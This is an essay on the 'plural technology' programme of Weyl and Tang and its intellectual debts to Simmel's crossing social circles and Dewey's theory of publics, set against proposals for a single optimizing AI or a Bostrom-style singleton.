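# Simmel, Dewey and Ostrom as Sources for Plural Technology

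## What plural technology proposes, and against what

Plural technology, which its advocates also call Plurality, is a programme for designing digital systems, including artificial intelligence (AI), so that people from many overlapping groups can cooperate while the groups stay distinct. The name goes back to 2016, when the programmer Audrey Tang joined Taiwan's cabinet with responsibility for *shùwèi*, Mandarin for both "digital" and "plural".

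The plural technology programme is one side of a dispute about where AI should lead. Its advocates want a future in which many institutions, made up of people and machines, overlap, check one another and learn from one another, and none decides everything. They oppose a future in which a single general intelligence works out what is best for everyone and does it. They rely on the sociologist Georg Simmel and the philosopher John Dewey, and they and others rely on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. None of the three wrote about AI, so it is fair to ask how much of the programme their work supports.

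### One intelligence for everyone

A single optimizing intelligence is one general AI system, or one centrally run family of systems, that pursues a single objective on behalf of everyone. Few people have proposed this outright. Eliezer Yudkowsky came closest in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he asked what a superintelligent AI should do once engineers knew how to give it a stable goal.

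Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but leave him without the diamond. The proposed AI would act on wishes rather than decisions, and would do so for all of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where those estimated wishes agree.

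Yudkowsky's plan includes several safeguards. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if the estimate became too chaotic, a young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to model how people influence one another. But all of this would happen inside the machine, which would simulate the conversation through which people might come to agree, without requiring them to have it.

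In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, the economist E. Glen Weyl (2022) says the AI field's leading ambition is a general intelligence that replaces "the messiness of plural cooperation" with optimization. This is partly fair. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) collect considerable evidence that the field focuses on single systems. Companies compete to release the next most capable model, benchmarks rank models one at a time, and forecasters ask when "the" first artificial general intelligence will arrive. Most research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, is framed around humanity facing one AI.

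The companies' stated aims are harder to pin down. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that the industry was building "a brain for the world", but he also called for superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". A brain that millions of people each direct to their own ends has no single objective, so it differs from what Yudkowsky described, although one company may still own it. Plural technologists are opposing a real habit of thought, but one that exists as a worked-out design mostly in theory.

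### Bostrom's singleton

Writers on this dispute often call the first picture a "singleton". Ramez Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, uses the word for one ultra-powerful AI built by people who are both the most trustworthy and the first to succeed. Tang, in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a September 2025 talk at DeepMind, uses it for a single AI that eventually manages everything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton", used it much more broadly. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could meet this definition. Bostrom also counts a moral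 code that spreads to everyone and enforces itself, provided it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the world.

A singleton and a single optimizing intelligence can exist without each other. A democratic world government would be a singleton even if it used no AI. If one general AI managed the world's economy towards a single goal, but several independent governments could each switch it off, it would be a single optimizing intelligence but not a singleton. A singleton may also be plural internally. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose inhabitants pursue their own goals.

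This makes the opposition between singleton and plurality less clear than Naam and Tang suggest. Tang wants many local AIs, each with engineered limits on its resources and scope, under a federation, which is a set of shared rules for peaceful dealings, similar to trade agreements between countries. If those rules bound every powerful AI on Earth and no one could break them, they would look a lot like Bostrom's self-enforcing code. Tang told a reader that the local AIs would coordinate "without a permanent apex", which leaves it unclear who would deal with an AI that breaks the rules.

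Cheating matters because it is the main reason anyone favours a singleton. Bostrom argues that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no participant wants but none can safely leave. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. In a divided world, a failing state loses ground to its rivals, some of its people emigrate, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton faces none of these checks. This argument for the plural side is about as good as any its own advocates have produced, though Bostrom himself thinks a singleton will more likely than not form.

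Critics of the plural future worry about competition. Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sees the appeal of giving everyone a personal AI to protect their interests, but warns that spreading powerful AI also raises the risk of catastrophe from competition. Readers of Tang's talk on the forum LessWrong argued more sharply that AIs that accept limits will lose to any AI that does not. Tang replied that limited, cooperative AIs can be stable where defence has the advantage over attack, and that people should work to create such a world, but this is a large condition to meet.

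Naam argues that the burden of proof lies with the critics, because plural societies have lasted and served their people well and the last century's worst catastrophes came from concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments. That is a reasonable place to start, but the critics are worried about an AI vastly more intelligent than everyone else, and Naam's evidence comes from contests between human societies, where no party had that advantage.

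### What plural technologists want to build

*Plurality*, the 2024 book by Weyl, Tang and a community of volunteers, has a chapter called *What is ⿻?* that briefly defines ⿻ (two overlapping squares) as "technology for collaboration across social difference". Weyl's earlier essay describes in more detail what this would involve. Institutions should recognize groups as well as individuals, and leave each matter to the group it mainly concerns. The rules between groups should favour none of them, and the list of recognized groups should change as society does.

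Weyl's remaining principle, "cooperation across diversity", is the most distinctive. Weyl would give more weight to a proposal with a thousand supporters from parties that usually oppose each other than to one with a thousand supporters from a single party. One reason is statistical. People in the same group tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra supporter from that group adds less evidence that the proposal is good.

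Weyl admits that pluralism in general sounds like something everybody loves, and that it is vaguer than the positions it opposes. It is defined partly by its two opponents, the single general intelligence and Web 3. Web 3 is a blockchain movement that, by Weyl's account, hopes to free "sovereign individuals" from social institutions altogether. The summary of *Plurality* likewise places Weyl and Tang between techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance.

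Taiwan is the best-known working example. Tang (2025) recalls in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* that in March 2024 Facebook was showing people in Taiwan an AI-generated likeness of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, offering investment advice. Such scams were defrauding people on a large scale, but the government did not want to censor the internet. It sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to help set the agenda online. Then 447 citizens, chosen to mirror the population, deliberated at 44 virtual tables, while AI systems transcribed the discussion, helped facilitate it and drafted summaries of the proposals. By Tang's account, the final package won more than 85 percent support across party lines, and the legislature passed the amendments within months.

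Tang was digital minister when the scams spread and is hardly a neutral witness. Still, the case is a concrete contrast with Yudkowsky's plan, because the AI only recorded the discussion while people reached the agreement themselves. The level of support for the law doesn't show whether it reduced fraud, or whether an ordinary expert committee would have written a worse one.

The programme's main advocates work in a handful of connected places:

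- **E. Glen Weyl** leads research at a special project of Microsoft that Microsoft Research, in *Plural Technology Collaboratory*, presents as building technologies to support diverse communities and collaboration across them.
- **Audrey Tang** was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador.
- **Danielle Allen** is a political philosopher at Harvard. The university's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation has links to the research workshop that Harvard's Ash Center advertises in *GETTING-Plurality*.
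- **Divya Siddarth** co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization that helped to run the Taiwanese assembly on scams.

Siddarth, Allen and Weyl also helped write *How AI Fails Us*, a 2021 essay against pursuing a single general intelligence.

By 2026 the word "plural" had spread to writers on a somewhat different subject, the organization of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diverse teams of agents will make deeper discoveries than one superintelligent agent, because they search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which gives conditions under which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best ones. The proof assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, another available solver can improve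 on it. That assumption may well fail for models trained on much the same text, since they could get stuck in the same places. Singer and Garzino Demo also do not object to the goal of superintelligence. One company could own every agent on their team and give them all the same objective, and the result would still be a single optimizing intelligence.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) address both concerns in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B do better on hard problems by staging something like a debate among several perspectives. They report establishing this causal link by deliberately amplifying the debate. They also propose that public bodies and companies use AI systems to check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a firm's hiring algorithm, for instance. A good result in the experiment,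 which concerns how a model reasons, is little evidence for the proposal, which concerns who may overrule whom.

Petter Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) starts from institutions and sets out seven principles for governing populations of agents, including accountable authority and human direction. It proposes testing these principles by running matched populations of agents under different rules. This approach is closer to the plural technologists' concern, and the tests would provide a kind of evidence that arguments from human history cannot.

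### The three thinkers

Georg Simmel (1858–1918) was a German philosopher and one of the founders of sociology. He used "social circle" to mean any group, from a family to a trade, church or party. He observed that a modern person belongs to many circles, and that the particular combination helps to make each person an individual. Plural technologists borrow this view of a person as an intersection of groups.

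John Dewey (1859–1952) was an American philosopher and pragmatist, who judged ideas by their practical consequences. He defined a public as all the people affected indirectly by others' dealings, when the effects are serious enough to need organized attention. Writers on plural technology take from him the idea that new technology creates new publics, whose members then have to discover that they form a public and learn how to act as one.

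Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. She studied how people manage common-pool resources, such as fisheries and aquifers. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. Plural technology borrows from her work the idea of polycentric governance, in which several formally independent decision-making centres act within shared rules and take account of each other.

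Weyl names Simmel and Dewey among the thinkers closest to his own position. He does not mention Ostrom, though he says in a note that "polycentrism" would be an accurate but less accessible name for his position. Evans and colleagues cite Ostrom's 1990 book on the commons when they call for AI institutions, and cite neither Simmel nor Dewey.

### Three tests of a faithful borrowing

**Is the text reported correctly?** Did the thinker write what the borrower says, with the same qualifications? Reading the original usually settles this.

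An idea is most at risk of losing its meaning when a description becomes a recommendation. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about how things are cannot, alone, yield a conclusion about how they ought to be, and Tang raises the same problem for AI. The definition in *Plurality* separates three claims: that society is a fabric of crossing affiliations, that diversity fuels progress if societies can harness it, and that they should use digital technology to do so. A sociologist's observation may support the first claim, but the other two need separate arguments.

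A borrowed finding may not hold if the conditions in the new case differ from the original ones. For example, a finding about people who meet every week may fail among strangers online, even if the borrower quotes it accurately.

In an invented example, a historian finds that a stretch of coast with four independent lighthouse crews lost fewer ships than a coast with one, because each crew could see the others' lamps and raised the alarm when one went dark. A software firm then cites her as having shown that competition saves lives, and urges hospitals to buy four AI systems for reading scans. The firm fails the first test because she wrote about crews watching each other's lamps, not competition. It fails the second because she explained a past record, and the firm's advice needs a further argument that the extra safety is worth the price of four systems. It fails the third because a scan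 with a missed tumour looks healthy, whereas anyone can see a dark lamp, and four systems trained on similar data may all miss the same tumour.

The hospitals might still be right to buy the four systems. If a trial showed that together they caught more tumours at a tolerable cost, the misreading of the historian would not matter to patients. An idea based on a misreading can still be good, but its supporters need separate evidence for it because they can no longer rely on the historian's.

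## Simmel on crossing social circles, 1890 to 1917

Georg Simmel published his argument about crossing circles twice, first as a chapter of *Über soziale Differenzierung* (*On Social Differentiation*, 1890) and then, reworked, as the sixth chapter of *Soziologie* (1908). English readers mostly know the later version as "The Web of Group-Affiliations", the title of Reinhard Bendix's 1955 translation. Simmel argued that people become individuals through the groups they belong to, provided those groups cut across one another. Later sociologists expressed part of this argument in algebra and tested another part on census data. But Simmel also wrote about divided loyalties, money and the part of a person that no group reaches, and these writings make the argument much less optimistic than a summary suggests.

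### Nested circles and crossing circles

Simmel starts with groups that people do not choose. According to Nicholas Spykman's digest, *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925), a medieval person belonged first to a village and later also to the people who served the same feudal lord. Only free associations, which people joined for their own reasons, gave them an active part in deciding their social position.

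Medieval people could belong to several groups at once, but these usually fitted inside one another. The Hanseatic League, a federation of trading towns, gave townspeople a stake in affairs far beyond their own town, but a weaver in Lübeck took part in it only because he was a citizen of Lübeck. Spykman calls such circles concentric. Because the weaver's neighbours belonged to the League in the same way, his membership did not set him apart from them.

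A chemist might sing in a choir, belong to a political party and play for a chess club. None of these four memberships follows from another. Many people share any one of them with her, but very few share all four. Simmel compared memberships to coordinates, with each additional one fixing a person's position more exactly.

Belonging to several circles also lets people bring more of their personality into social life, as Spykman puts it. A guild governed most of its members' lives, while a modern association involves only one side of a person. New circles can also form across old ones. Simmel's example was the women's movement of his time. Women of every class shared an interest in their legal status, their property and the guardianship of their children, so they formed a circle that cut across their families.

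A group that draws its members from everywhere does not always have this effect. The Catholic clergy recruits from all classes, so as a body it crosses every other circle. But the individual priest gives up his former ties, and even his name, on joining, so in Spykman's summary the crossing exists only for the clergy as a class.

*Georg Simmel's Theory of Intersecting Social Circles*, an LSU teaching page, contrasts societies whose groups overlap a lot with societies whose groups overlap only a little, and places distinct individuals in the latter. If the choir, the party and the chess club all have the same fifty members, belonging to them doesn't distinguish any of the fifty from the others. The groups need some members in common to connect them, but membership of one should be a poor guide to membership of another.

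### Counting the combinations

A simple calculation, which is not Simmel's, shows the difference between nested and crossing groups. A person's profile is the record of which groups they belong to and which they don't. If ten groups are nested, the smallest one a person belongs to determines the rest of their profile, so only 11 profiles are possible, one for each group and one for people who belong to none. If the ten groups are independent, a person can belong to any combination of them, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible profiles.

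In a population of a million, where each independent group contains half the people, the results are:

| Groups | Possible profiles | Average number of people per profile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten nested | 11 | 90,909 |
| Ten in five identical pairs | 32 | 31,250 |
| Ten independent | 1,024 | 977 |
| Twenty independent | 1,048,576 | about 1 |

The second row shows how quickly the effect shrinks when members of one group also tend to belong to another. If all party members, and nobody else, read the party newspaper, counting its readers as a tenth group adds nothing.

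Real groups are rarely independent, and most contain far less than half the population. When groups are small, crossing circles help distinguish the people who join them but do very little to distinguish people who join none. If each of the ten independent groups had only a tenth of the people, about 349,000 people would belong to none and share the same profile, while someone who belonged to exactly three particular groups would share theirs with only about 478 people.

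### Two meanings of "individual"

A rare profile makes someone an individual only in a fairly thin sense, since a serial number is rarer still. In his short book *Grundfragen der Soziologie* (*Basic Questions of Sociology*, 1917), Simmel distinguished two ideals that are both called individualism. Quantitative individualism, which he associated with the eighteenth century, holds that people are free and equal, and that each counts as one. Qualitative individualism, which he associated with the nineteenth century and especially with the Romantics, holds that each person is incomparable and should become what only they can be. The contents list of *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, an English collection of his work, places qualitative individualism under "the incomparability of the individual".

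The two ideals can require different things. One person, one vote follows from the quantitative ideal and applies regardless of what makes a voter unusual. The crossing of circles bears mainly on the qualitative ideal, because it explains how people come to differ. It gives no reason to treat them as equals, so anyone who holds both ideals has to justify equality on other grounds.

Simmel also thought that distinct people and distinct groups trade off against each other. A member of a small, close group has little room to be unusual, but the group has a strong character. As the group grows, its members gain room to differ and the group loses some of its distinctness. Spykman states this as a rule that the social and individual sides of a person's life keep a roughly fixed proportion and only change their form. If the rule is right, it is a problem for plural technologists, who want both distinct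 people and distinct groups. But Simmel backed it with examples rather than measurements, and it's hard to see how anyone would measure it.

### The part that stays outside

The clearest limit on this account of social circles comes from *How is Society Possible?*, an excursus in the first chapter of *Soziologie*. Simmel borrows a question from Immanuel Kant, who asked how nature is possible and answered that the mind assembles scattered sense impressions into an ordered world. Simmel replies that a society needs no outside observer to assemble it, because its members do so themselves by knowing that they are connected. He then asks what people must take for granted for this to work, and gives three answers.

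Simmel writes that people see one another through their groups, "as through a veil". An officer sees another officer as a comrade, and a civilian who meets him cannot forget that he is an officer. People miss part of the person and fill in what they do not know with what they expect of the type. This weakens the hopeful reading of group memberships as coordinates that mark out an individual. The chemist may have a combination of memberships that nobody else has, but people in the choir still see her as a soprano, and people in the party as a canvasser.

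Simmel's next answer is that no group contains the whole of any member. An official is never only an official, and his life outside the role affects how he does the job and how others deal with him. Simmel considers this a condition of social life, which he says is possible only because life "is not entirely social". He names the stranger, the enemy, the criminal and the pauper as people who matter to a group largely because it excludes them.

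How much of themselves people hold back depends on the relationship or role. Lovers hold back almost nothing from each other, and a priest's office absorbs nearly everything he is. The money economy is at the other extreme, where buyer and seller meet in their economic roles and leave their personalities out.

Simmel accepts that people are made up, from moment to moment, of their relations with others. He also holds that the same life, with all the same contents, is wholly the person's own when seen from inside. Each description covers the whole life and neither can replace the other, so he does not treat a person as a private core with some social roles attached. The statement that a person is the intersection of their groups fairly reports only the first description. A complete list of someone's memberships, which some digital identity schemes try to approximate, would leave out the person's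 life as seen from inside.

In his last answer, on vocation, Simmel says that people act as if society had a place that suits them and needed what they in particular can do. He calls this an assumption and says that real societies fall short of it. He adds that a society which met it fully would be perfect only as a society, not necessarily just or happy.

Lechner's *How Is Society Possible?* (2022) argues that these assumptions are neither necessary nor sufficient for people to conceive of a society at all. That may well be right. If so, the excursus fails to answer Kant's question, but the observation that groups never contain the whole of their members can still hold without the philosophical argument.

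### Divided loyalties, rival masters and money

A person who belongs to several social circles faces demands from each. Someone who marries, for example, joins a second family and is drawn into its quarrels. Simmel thought such conflicts could divide a person internally, but that having to reconcile them could also make the person more aware of being a single self. He gave no rule for predicting which would happen.

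Circles can also benefit their members at other people's expense. Merchants who compete with one another still form associations, and their customers pay for this cooperation. Spykman lists the purposes of these associations as commercial legislation, the prestige of the class and the maintenance of prices.

In *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, Simmel considers people who are subject to several superiors at odds with one another, and finds that the consequences can be very different. A servant who owes complete obedience to two quarrelling masters is worse off than with one, because each will punish him for obeying the other. Someone who owes each superior only a limited duty may gain freedom by playing them off against each other. Whether people benefit from having many centres of power above them therefore depends on whether they have any standing of their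 own.

Simmel gives secrecy its own chapter in *Soziologie*, just before the one on crossing circles. He treats concealment as an ordinary part of social life, since every relationship rests on people knowing some things about each other and not others. Crossing circles make concealment easier, because the people in someone's choir need not know about their party. The counting example also shows how fragile this concealment is. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts are nearly enough to pick one person out of a million, so anyone who can combine the membership lists can often identify the member.

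Money did much to separate people from their old circles. Simmel writes in *Das Geld in der modernen Cultur* (*Money in Modern Culture*) that a person in the Middle Ages was bound to a community, an estate, a feudal union or a guild, and that their personality was fused with its interests. Payment loosened these ties, because someone who pays a fee owes nothing further. Modern free associations are hard to imagine without this. But the freedom came from the same impersonal dealings that, in the excursus, leave the personality out of the exchange altogether.

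Simmel called the wider problem the "tragedy of culture". *Georg Simmel's political thought* (Moebius, 2021) explains that people produce more and more technology, science and art, until no one can absorb enough of it to be shaped by it as a person. Joining more circles does not obviously help, since each brings more to absorb. Moebius also reads Simmel as thinking that the problem could not be changed, which makes his view an unlikely starting point for a programme of reform.

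### Did Simmel recommend anything?

Simmel's chapter on crossing circles does not recommend any institution, such as a council, a voting rule or a way of recognizing groups. This fits the task he set for sociology in 1890, to describe the forms in which people live together and find the rules by which groups and their members behave.

Simmel was also wary of general rules about how groups affect people. In the introduction to the 1890 book, he observes that one can argue equally plausibly that love for a narrow circle opens the heart to wider ones or closes it to them. He thought each claim was true in some cases, and that the mistake was failing to specify which. This passage is a difficulty for anyone who cites him for the view that belonging to many groups makes people cooperate.

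Simmel's political views would disappoint a plural technologist. Moebius describes them as an aristocratic individualism, strongly influenced by Friedrich Nietzsche. Its highest ideal was a person who lives by their own law. Simmel expected only a minority to achieve this and thought everyone else would have to follow general rules. But he also believed that this individualism must first pass through the "hard school" of egalitarian socialism. The closest he came to a social programme was wanting enough intermediate levels between rich and poor to make the divide less sharp. He also took part in the middle-class women's movement.

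During the First World War, Simmel wrote in support of the German cause. His understanding of crossing social circles evidently did not stop him from putting the nation first. Moebius argues that this support was consistent with Simmel's earlier thought, because he applied the idea of an individual law to the German state.

Simmel's description may still be correct, but anyone who wants to build institutions around crossing circles needs evidence about what effects such circles have.

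### Breiger's matrix

The first step towards such evidence was a way to write the idea down. In *The Duality of Persons and Groups* (1974), the American sociologist Ronald Breiger took Simmel's thought that groups meet in a person just as people meet in a group, and expressed it in a single table. Each row is a person and each column a group, with a 1 for membership and a 0 otherwise. Here is an invented case:

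| | Choir | Union | Parish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bruno | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clara | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dieter | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Call this table *A*. Its transpose, *A*ᵀ, is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying *A* by *A*ᵀ compares every person with every other. For Anna and Bruno, multiply their entries column by column and add the results: 1×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 1. They share one group, the choir. The whole product is:

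| *A* × *A*ᵀ | Anna | Bruno | Clara | Dieter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bruno | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clara | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dieter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal shows how many groups each person belongs to, and the other cells show how many groups two people share. Multiplying in the opposite order compares the groups instead:

| *A*ᵀ × *A* | Choir | Union | Parish |
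|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choir | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Union | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Parish | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Now the diagonal gives the size of each group, and the other cells give the number of members that two groups have in common. The choir and the union share one member, Anna. Both products come from the same list of memberships, which is what Breiger meant by duality. He applied the method to 1930s records from the American South showing which of 18 women had attended which of 14 social events.

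The multiplication loses information. Anna and Bruno share one group, Bruno and Clara another, and Anna and Clara a third, and the three never all meet together. The table of people shows one shared group for each pair, as it would if all three sang in one choir. The matrix also gives a choir the same weight as a family unless someone assigns different weights, and it has no column for the part of Anna that belongs to no group.

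### Who marries whom

Breiger's matrix shows who could meet whom, but not whether crossing circles bring people together. Peter Blau and Joseph Schwartz tested this in *Crosscutting Social Circles* (1984), using the 1970 census to study marriages in the 125 largest metropolitan areas of the United States. They chose marriage as a hard test because most people prefer a spouse from their own group, so any effect of social structure would have to appear despite that preference.

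An invented town can illustrate the reasoning. Half the people are Catholic and half Protestant, and half farm while the other half keep shops. Everyone marries within their own occupation, and nobody cares about a spouse's religion. If all the farmers are Protestant and all the shopkeepers Catholic, there will be no mixed marriages. If each occupation is half Catholic and half Protestant, about half the marriages will be mixed. The townspeople have the same preferences in both cases, but in the second, their preference for their own occupation leads many of them to marry outside their religion.

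Blau and Schwartz compared metropolitan areas by how varied their populations were, in differences such as national origin, region of birth and occupation, and by how far these divisions crossed or lined up. On the whole, the results supported the theory. People married outside their group more often in areas with more variety and in areas where the divisions cut across one another.

Part of the result about variety follows almost directly from arithmetic. If couples formed at random, a city split 90 to 10 between two groups would have 18 percent mixed marriages, and one split evenly would have 50 percent. The study also found that people's preference for their own group did not cancel out this difference. The result about crossing divisions is more valuable for plural technology because it concerns the structure Simmel described and shows an effect on what people do.

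The study offers limited guidance for designing institutions. It compares places at one time, so it cannot rule out that tolerant people moved to the more mixed cities. The divisions had also developed over generations, in places where people met at work and in the street. And two people choosing to marry is very different from two hostile groups agreeing on a law.

### When memberships help or hinder each other

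The counting example wrongly assumes that memberships have no effect on one another. Ramos (2025), in *The structure of identity facilitation and interference*, surveyed people in the United States about which of their identities made others easier or harder to live up to. These identities include roles such as mother, group memberships, categories such as race and values such as patriotism, so the term is broader than Simmel's circles. Ramos then drew two networks, one for help and one for interference, and grouped identities that had similar links to the rest.

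The theory behind the survey concerns how a person's identities affect each other, not just how many circles the person belongs to. It predicts that identities help each other when they make similar demands, as being a liberal and being an environmentalist do, or when one supplies money, contacts or a sense of purpose that another needs. It also predicts that demanding identities interfere with others and suffer more interference themselves. Some pairs conflict in content, and Ramos's example is a health worker who campaigns against vaccines. The clusters largely matched these predictions.

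Pairs that clash are also rare, because few people can keep them up. If so, the most unusual combinations are also the most tiring to hold, though they do the most to make a person distinct and could connect the most distant groups. Ramos expects conflicts caused by circumstances, such as losing a job, to fall more heavily on disadvantaged people. A survey of how people see their own identities cannot show whether people who bear the strain help bring their groups together.

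Crossing may matter most in the case of political parties. In *We are Many*, Baldassarri (2025) uses Simmel to argue against the view, held by many writers on American politics, that party loyalty has become a "mega-identity" that absorbs religion, race and taste, so that circles which used to cross now align. When asked which identities matter to them, 85 percent of Americans do not mention a party, and surveys that push independents to pick a side make the country look more divided than it is. She thinks laboratory studies make this worse by presenting people with caricatures of the two parties.

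This correction is useful, though what people call important may be a poor guide to whom they befriend, hire or marry. Baldassarri accepts that voters have sorted more neatly into parties and like the other side less. She blames politicians for much of this, which suggests that people's social circles can cross and still have little effect on how a country is governed.

Her historical examples support the same argument. In nineteenth-century Paris, workers also belonged to guilds and neighbourhoods, and particular relationships and events determined which of these loyalties brought them onto the streets. In Renaissance Florence, the Medici family built a party out of factions with contradictory interests. Cosimo de' Medici held a position where their networks crossed and kept his aims obscure, so each faction could interpret his actions in its own way and his opponents found him hard to counter.

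## Dewey on publics and social inquiry, 1916 to 1939

Simmel described how groups intersect but did not recommend any particular arrangement of them. John Dewey did, and between 1916 and 1939 he worked out what that arrangement would require of schools, newspapers, governments and eventually industry. Plural technology can readily draw on his interest in many overlapping groups, but it fits less easily with his view that modern life had produced too many publics, or with his wish in the 1930s for society to plan its economy.

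### Two measures of a good society

In chapter 7 of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey wanted a way to judge some societies better than others without inventing an ideal one. He counted a gang of thieves as a society, because its members are loyal to one another and share an aim. He noticed that the members of any group, including a gang, share some interests, and that the group has some dealings with outsiders. He based one measure on each trait. The first is how many interests the members consciously share and how varied they are, and the second is how fully and freely the group deals with other groups.

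A hypothetical fishing village does poorly on shared interests if its people share only a wish for high prices. It does better if they also insure one another's boats, teach the children to sail and keep a common record of the catch. The sharing must be mutual, so the village would still do badly if one family owned every boat and the rest obeyed for wages. On outside dealings, the village does well if it swaps records with villages upstream and sends its children to the town school, but badly if it drives unfamiliar boats off the water.

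A village can easily be warm toward its members and hostile to outsiders. Dewey made the same observation about families, but he gave no unit for measuring either quality and no rule for weighing one against the other.

Dewey's own examples include a despotic state. The despot and his subjects share some interests, but he appeals only to their fear and hope of reward, so most of what they could contribute goes unused. Dewey thought the rulers suffered too, as their art turned into display and their knowledge became overspecialized. The chapter, *The Democratic Conception in Education*, ends by describing an undesirable society as one with barriers to communication, both among its members and with outsiders.

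Both measures led Dewey to democracy, which he saw as primarily a way of living together and secondarily a form of government. He still needed a reason why groups should have more of the traits they already have. His main one was that varied contact brings novelty, and novelty makes people think. This claim could be tested, but the chapter only illustrates it.

### From a private sale to a state

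In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) began his account of the state with the effects of people's actions on others. He thought political philosophers had been wrong to explain the state by its supposed cause, such as a contract, a social instinct or the will of God. He considered a conversation between two people private if it left nobody else better or worse off. If the two were merchants planning to corner a market, their conversation became a public matter because the plan would harm other people.

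A polluted river illustrates Dewey's reasoning, though the example is not his. A paper mill sells paper to a printer. Both gain, and the sale seems to concern only them. But the mill empties its bleaching vats into the river, and a fishing village downstream catches fewer fish. The villagers had no part in the sale, so their loss is an indirect consequence of it.

At first the villagers suffer the loss without knowing its cause, and some blame the weather while others blame the herons. Dewey held that people cannot organize against a harm they feel but have not traced to its source. Then the schoolteacher notices that the bad weeks follow the days when the mill empties its vats. The villagers, along with a brewer who draws river water and parents whose children swim there, now know that they share an interest in what the mill does, which makes them a public even if they disagree about everything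 else.

They cannot all watch the mill, so they appoint a warden, pay her from a levy and let her inspect and fine. For Dewey, a public that acts through officers in this way is a state. He used "state" and "officer" to name functions, and even counted parents as officers of a family, so a river board with one warden has the essentials of a state.

Dewey judged whether an indirect effect calls for an official, such as a river warden, by whether its consequences reach far, keep recurring and are beyond repair. A single mill spill that the river clears by evening would hardly qualify, but daily bleaching that destroys the spawning beds would. He admitted that these are matters of degree and that people have to find the boundary by trial. His definition leaves open who decides, and the mill's owner, the villagers and the mill hands who could lose their wages will all draw the line in different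 places.

A public also depends on what people believe about consequences, and those beliefs can be wrong. Dewey pointed out that religion was a public affair as long as people thought impiety brought famine and defeat on everyone. Given that belief, he wrote, persecution was as justifiable as hostility to any crime. He used the case to show that the line between private and public moves over time. It also shows that the theory gives little protection to people whose neighbours wrongly think them harmful.

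### Too many publics

Forty years later, the mill has closed and the river board still inspects the site. The fish are dying again, this time because of fertilizer from thousands of farms across three counties. The farms expanded after a railway connected them to distant markets. No single farm does noticeable damage. The board can fine a mill on its own stretch of river but has no power over a farm two counties away, and its officers have posts and budgets to defend.

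In Dewey's account, new technology changes how people act together, which changes whom their actions affect. The resulting public inherits institutions that served an older one. Those institutions are also the regular means of making changes, so the new public has to break the forms it would normally work through. Dewey thought this was why states so often change their form only by revolution.

Dewey's main example was the United States. Americans were using habits inherited from the town meeting to run a continent linked by railways and telegraphs. During the First World War, foreign demand and official urging led farmers to expand. Afterwards, buyers abroad could not afford even pre-war quantities, and farmers had to pay off mortgages from the boom while prices fell. Dewey wrote that farmers had no more control over this than over the climate. About half of eligible voters voted, and he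 thought much of the apathy arose because people could not connect their troubles with any issue on the ballot.

Dewey thought that the public still existed, but he wrote that "there are too many publics", which overlap and have little to hold them together. One person might belong to publics concerned with milk, tram fares, tariffs and electric power without having time to follow any of them.

In Simmel's account, crossing circles made people individuals, and Blau and Schwartz found that crossing divisions led to more mixed marriages. Dewey, however, saw crossing publics as part of the difficulty. Simmel's chemist knows that she sings in a choir, but someone can belong to one of Dewey's publics for years without knowing it, as the villagers did. Evidence that shared membership brings people together therefore has little bearing on people who are merely affected by the same thing.

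Dewey considered the problem mainly intellectual. He thought the public had to find out what was affecting it before it could choose suitable institutions, and that discussing political machinery before then was "somewhat futile". This is a difficulty for proposals that begin with a new voting rule.

### Lippmann's challenge

The journalist Walter Lippmann had drawn a bleaker conclusion from much the same facts. His *Public Opinion* (1922) begins on a remote island in 1914, where English, French and German residents went on living as friends for over six weeks after their countries had gone to war, because the mail had not arrived. Lippmann thought everyone is in this position most of the time, acting on pictures in their heads assembled from scraps of news and stereotypes. In his view, newspapers could do little to correct these pictures, because they report visible events, such as a strike,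 and rarely the conditions behind them. He proposed bureaus of independent experts to gather the facts, chiefly for the officials who make decisions.

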